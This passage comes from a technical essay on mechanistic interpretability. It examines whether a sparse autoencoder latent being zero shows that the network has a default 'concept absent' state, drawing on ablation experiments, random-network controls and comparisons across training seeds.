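So ablating a single latent may not remove a concept, and the model may still use the concept even if the ablation has a weak effect. This could be one reason zero ablation failed in the unlearning experiments. It may also be why researchers sometimes set latents to negative values. In many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set latents to the negative of their original values instead of ablating them, and they discuss this choice together with the variance that their transcoders leave unexplained.

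Another option is to edit the error as well. If d is the latent's direction, with length 1, the experimenter can subtract both the latent's contribution and the part of the error that lies along d:

x − f d − (d · ε) d.

For latent 1 on (3, 1) in the ReLU version, this gives (0.2, 1), which leaves only the bias along that direction. Sun and colleagues edited dense latents similarly, setting the activation's value along a direction to that of the decoder bias. This kind of edit treats everything in the error along d as the same concept, but thousands of directions overlap in a real model, so this part of the error probably contains traces of many other things.

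Dropping the error would remove any trace of the concept in it, but would also remove everything else the dictionary missed. A better check is to train a probe for the concept on the errors alone. If the probe detects the concept on tokens where the latent is zero, the zero doesn't mean that the concept is absent from the activation, although the experimenter still has to test whether the model uses it.

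### Would larger dictionaries solve the problem?

These problems may be specific to today's dictionaries. A larger dictionary has latents for more concepts, so it should leave less in the error. There is some evidence for this. Marks and colleagues observed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. Engels and colleagues found that the total error shrinks as dictionaries become wider, mostly because its linear part shrinks, as expected if new latents were picking up missing concepts.

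Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed at about the same share of the activation's variance as dictionary width increased more than tenfold at fixed L0. It decreased somewhat in the other layers they examined, though few dictionaries were available there. Wider and narrower dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. From the trends for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted that some linear error would remain too, however wide the dictionary became. This prediction extrapolates from one family of dictionaries, and a different training method could break the trend.

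The results for transcoders are similar. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on a model's output they could trace back through latents to the prompt rather than to an error. In a representative graph from the transcoder with 10 million latents, the figure was 61%. Adding latents raised such scores, but with diminishing returns. They also compared how the original model and their error-corrected copy responded to edits. The match seemed to get slightly worse with larger transcoders, so a smaller error doesn't guarantee a more faithful description of how the model works.

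Raising L0 reduces the nonlinear error more reliably than adding latents does. However, the first-letter latents fired more often on the wrong words when L0 was high.

Even a perfect reconstruction would guarantee only that everything in the activation is in the latents or the bias, not that a concept is in the latent a researcher has labelled with it. Wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption, so adding latents can move a concept from the reconstruction error into a more specific latent while the general one stays at zero.

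Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense channel, which would carry a few directions directly to the output without any sparsity. The rank must be low because an SAE with an unrestricted linear channel could copy its input without using the latents. The channel would probably reduce the error, but like a transcoder's skip connection, it would still contribute to the output when every latent is zero.

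## Whether the default belongs to the network or to the dictionary

Training a dictionary on a network does not change how the network runs. A latent may usually be zero because of how the network represents its inputs, or only because of how researchers trained the dictionary.

The artefact objection is that the zeros come from the dictionary's training. A TopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and k = 32 sets 99.9% of its latents to zero on every input, and it would do the same if the inputs were random noise. Premise 1 of the argument for zero, that a latent is zero on most inputs, is therefore true whatever the network computes. An L1 penalty doesn't fix the number of zeros, but it produces them for almost any data.

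A realist about latents can reply that training can force a dictionary to use few latents but can't guarantee a good reconstruction. If a few latents can rebuild most of an activation, that is a fact about the activation, and the simplest explanation is that the network represents only a few concepts at a time.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports a comparison that gives each side some support. Li trained ReLU SAEs on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which produce one activation for each small image patch. Li also trained SAEs with the same settings on Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the encoder's activations.

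| | Latents | Mean L0, real activations | Mean L0, noise | Unexplained variance, real | Unexplained variance, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 819 | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 376 | 4.5% | 7.4% |

About 87% of latents are zero even on noise, so zeros alone are weak evidence about the network. But the dictionary reconstructs real activations better than noise while using only about a quarter as many active latents, so real activations must have some structure, beyond their covariance, that suits a sparse code.

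This structure need not come from anything the network learned. Most words and topics are missing from any given sentence, so a network that only passed on its input might also have activations that a sparse code describes well.

### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), and others had random ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a different random vector each time the same token occurred.

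Automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE were scored by how well a language model could use them to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models.

If a test gives similar scores whether or not a network has learned anything, a high score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned. It doesn't follow that every latent is an artefact, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this. They also found that latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in later layers of the trained networks fired on a wider range, a difference the scores didn't reflect. Some of these wider-ranging latents still matched their descriptions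 well. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the tests did separate trained from random networks, for one-layer language models and for models trained on chess games.

The random networks show that a latent's zeros can be accurate even if the network has not learned a default. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, all of one latent's strongest activations are on the word "trainers". If the latent fires on every instance of that word, a zero correctly indicates that the word is absent, and premise 2 holds for it. But the word is absent from most tokens because it is rare in English, and the network's activations reflect that rarity without any learning.

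A short calculation shows how a random layer can preserve such zeros. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are concept directions and most of the coefficients in z are zero. After a layer multiplies it by any matrix W, the activation is

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the coefficients are the same, including the zeros.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which each sample combined a few directions, and on Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. The structured data allowed much sparser codes at the same reconstruction quality, but this advantage almost disappeared after both datasets had passed through an untrained two-layer MLP. This suggests that an untrained MLP can make activations suit a sparse code even when its input has no such structure, which weakens the realist reply. It also limits what Li's comparison shows, because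 Li's noise had the covariance of the encoder's activations but had not passed through an untrained network.

### Known concepts and random directions

With a real network, nobody knows the true concepts, so researchers can't check whether the latents match them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from known concepts instead. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them with positive coefficients. In one version, all concepts were equally common, so each had a coefficient of exactly zero, meaning it was absent, in 99.4% of activations.

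The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right target L0. When the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 directions, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, where some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common concepts.

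Even when activations are made of sparse concepts and a dictionary explains about 70% of the variance with few latents, most of its latents can be zero for reasons unrelated to any one concept. The TopK result shows that this isn't inevitable. The concepts in this experiment were independent of each other, unlike real ones, and the reconstructions explained less of the variance than the 85% that a JumpReLU SAE explained on Gemma-2-2B.

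Korznikov and colleagues used that model to compare fully trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values. One of their tests measures whether transferring latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

| | What training can't change | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
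|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder rows | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the fully trained SAEs, but it isn't very random. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. The soft-frozen version's encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be zero.

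The frozen encoder is the most relevant version for the default state, because a random direction determines which tokens can activate a latent, and training adjusts only the threshold. About 30% of these latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90. However, when researchers picked the best single latent for each of several concepts, the frozen encoder reached an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

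Finding one latent whose zeros fit a concept is weak evidence that the network has a matching off state, because random encoder rows also produce such latents. But a typical trained latent is much easier to interpret than a typical random one, so training does find patterns of zeros that random directions miss.

### Ablating the matching latent in another dictionary

If the default belongs to the network, it shouldn't depend on the random numbers that start a dictionary's training, called the seed. Li tested whether an ablation has the same effect in SAEs that differ only in their seed. Each latent in one SAE gets exactly one match in another, chosen so that the matched decoder directions agree as closely as possible overall. Li zero-ablated a latent, separately zero-ablated its match, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error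 is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

| | Latents | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
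| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

Li also tested SAEs with twice as many latents on DINOv2 layer 11, and the share fell from 70% to 41%. This comparison is less clean than the others because Li had used the wider setting to design the test.

Two latents can have the same direction but be zero on different patches. Li separates these factors by computing the same error at the layer where the edit happens, before the rest of the network runs. There it equals

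1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, and ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all patches. If the latents fire on different patches, ρ is low. Suppose both latents have the same decoder direction and each equals 1 on 100 patches and 0 elsewhere, but they share only 80 of those patches. Then r = c = 1 and ρ = 0.8, so the error is 0.4 and the pair fails at this layer.

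Li confirmed that it matters which inputs a latent is zero on. When Li shuffled an SAE's encoder rows among its latents but kept every decoder direction, none of 640 pairs passed.

Li also matched latents with SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This control is less demanding than it seems, because the formula can't go below 1 − (cρ)² for any r. The error at the edited layer therefore exceeds 0.25 unless cρ is at least 0.87, and random directions almost never agree that closely. A stricter control would keep the directions similar and randomise only which inputs make the latents fire, as the shuffled encoder does.

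For a pair that passes, the random start doesn't determine when the latent is zero. But both SAEs have the same penalty, width and training data, so they can share the same bias. A penalty makes the rarer of two states "on" for every seed, as the swap of f for c − f showed. Absorption could also recur, so that the "starts with S" latents in both SAEs are zero on "short". Agreement between seeds is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a network-level default.

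The failures are also hard to interpret. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that subspaces can recur across seeds where individual latents don't. If so, the network may determine which directions a group of latents covers without determining when each latent in the group is zero.

### Many latents for one quantity

One would expect this if a network represents some concepts as curves. Bhalla and colleagues found such curves in Llama 3.1 8B and examined how SAEs of five designs reconstructed them. The SAEs used many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions.

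When the input was a year, many latents tracked the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A hypothetical latent for years ending in 4 would fire on 1984, be zero on 1985 and fire again on 1994. Its zero on 1985 would mean that the last digit isn't 4, which isn't a neutral state of the concept "year".

A dictionary can divide up a curve in many equally good ways. On the earlier circle of weekdays, suppose a latent fires on any day within 60 degrees of its centre. In one dictionary, a latent centred on Monday fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. In another, a latent centred halfway between Monday and Tuesday fires only on those two days. For Sunday, the first latent is active and the second is zero, though the network's representation of Sunday is the same. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom is one reason SAEs with different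 seeds learn different latents.

Li partly tested this idea by replacing each match with a combination of latents from the second SAE, either a sum of up to eight or a fitted weighted sum of all of them. This raised the number of passes only slightly, for example from 304 to at most 345 at DINOv2 layer 6. The result is evidence against the view that most unmatched latents split into several in the other SAE. It is weaker evidence against the view that the two SAEs divide a curve differently, because adding latents that each cover a wider or shifted range may not reproduce the range of the original.

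A better test would compare whole groups of latents across dictionaries. If a text mentions no day, every latent for days should be zero, however the dictionary divides the circle. Ablating the whole group should then have a similar effect in every dictionary, even if no single latent has a match in the others, in which case the default would belong to the group.

To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on which latents are active together. After accounting for how often each latent fires, the model assigns a positive link to pairs that tend to fire together and a negative link to pairs that tend to replace each other. These links separated latents for colours, days and temperature much better than similarity between decoder directions did, although this check used only three latents per concept. The method also found a group for uncertainty about scientific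 measurements, which the researchers hadn't been looking for.

Some evidence suggests that larger structures also recur across networks. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from different models' SAEs by how strongly their activations correlate. The decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged more similarly in the two models than those of random pairs. However, they kept only pairs whose strongest examples shared a keyword, so the result covers the latents that match best. Similar training text could also produce similar arrangements.

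### Testing for a network-level default

A network-level default would have to pass three kinds of test:

| Test | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries with different seeds, widths and sparsity levels agree on when a concept is absent | Li measured how closely matched latents' activations agree across seeds | Direct comparisons on language models that vary all three |
| Later layers treat the latent's zero as neutral | Wieciech and colleagues edited signed latents above and below zero | Ordinary latents |
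| An ablation has the same effect in another dictionary | Li tested SAEs with different seeds in vision encoders | Language models, and SAEs that differ in width, sparsity or design |

Agreement between two latents over all tokens is weak evidence that they are related, just as agreement between labels for a rare concept is. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens agree on 98% of all tokens, but on only 0.5% of the tokens where at least one fires.

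Existing results suggest that many latents would fail when the width changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, by Lin and Liu, discusses a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that about a third of the larger SAE's latents were absent from the smaller one. Absorption tends to increase with width, so it would also make general latents disagree.

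To test whether zero is neutral, we have to look at what later layers do. Let u be how far an activation extends along a latent's direction. If later layers respond only to max(0, u − 1), every value of u below 1 has the same effect, and the network has an off state that includes zero. If they respond to 0.5u, moving from 0 to −2 has as large an effect as moving from 0 to 2, and zero has no special status. An experimenter could take tokens on which the latent is inactive, move the activation slightly both ways along the latent's direction, and check whether the output stays the same.

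The evidence from signed latents fits the second pattern better, since their effects changed fairly steadily from negative to positive values. Ordinary latents might behave differently, and nobody seems to have tested a broad sample of them this way. The clearest case of a network-level off state is a transcoder latent that copies a ReLU neuron, because the network itself then computes the zero.

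All these tests also need untrained networks as a comparison, because in a network that has learned nothing, the latent for "trainers" might well recur across seeds and ablating it might have a stable effect on the output. A property can also depend on the activations without being a default. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of dense latents and retrained, few new dense latents appeared, but this doesn't show that the network treats zeros in those latents as neutral.

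### A default relative to a chosen dictionary

A default may not have to belong to the network. Hitchcock allows defaults to vary with the level of analysis, so a researcher could choose a dictionary, stipulate that zero is the default for its latents, and report what follows.

This is enough to explain what an edit did. The change in the output after a zero ablation is a fact about the network, even if the latent's direction came from a poor dictionary or was chosen at random.

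A default defined by the dictionary isn't enough to support claims about what the network represents. Suppose one dictionary has a "starts with S" latent that fires on "short", while in another dictionary a more specific latent has absorbed that feature, so the S latent is zero on "short". Ablating the S latent on "short" changes the model's spelling with the first dictionary and does nothing with the second. These results don't conflict, because the ablation subtracts the S direction in the first case and nothing in the second. The S latent contributed to the answer relative to the first dictionary but not the second, yet whether the network used the word's first letter can't depend on which dictionary someone trained.

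Lin and Liu argue that researchers who make causal claims should state the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section for this. One assumption they identify for SAEs is that the dictionary recovers the directions the model uses, not an arbitrary alternative. A claim that a concept is absent because its latent is zero depends on at least a version of this assumption for that latent, while a claim about an edit in one dictionary does not.

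Reporting how a result varies across dictionaries would show how much it depends on the choice of dictionary. For a latent from Li's SigLIP dictionaries, a researcher could report the ablation's effect and the number of other seeds in which the matching latent reproduces it. For about a third of the sampled latents, the match would reproduce the effect in all four other seeds.
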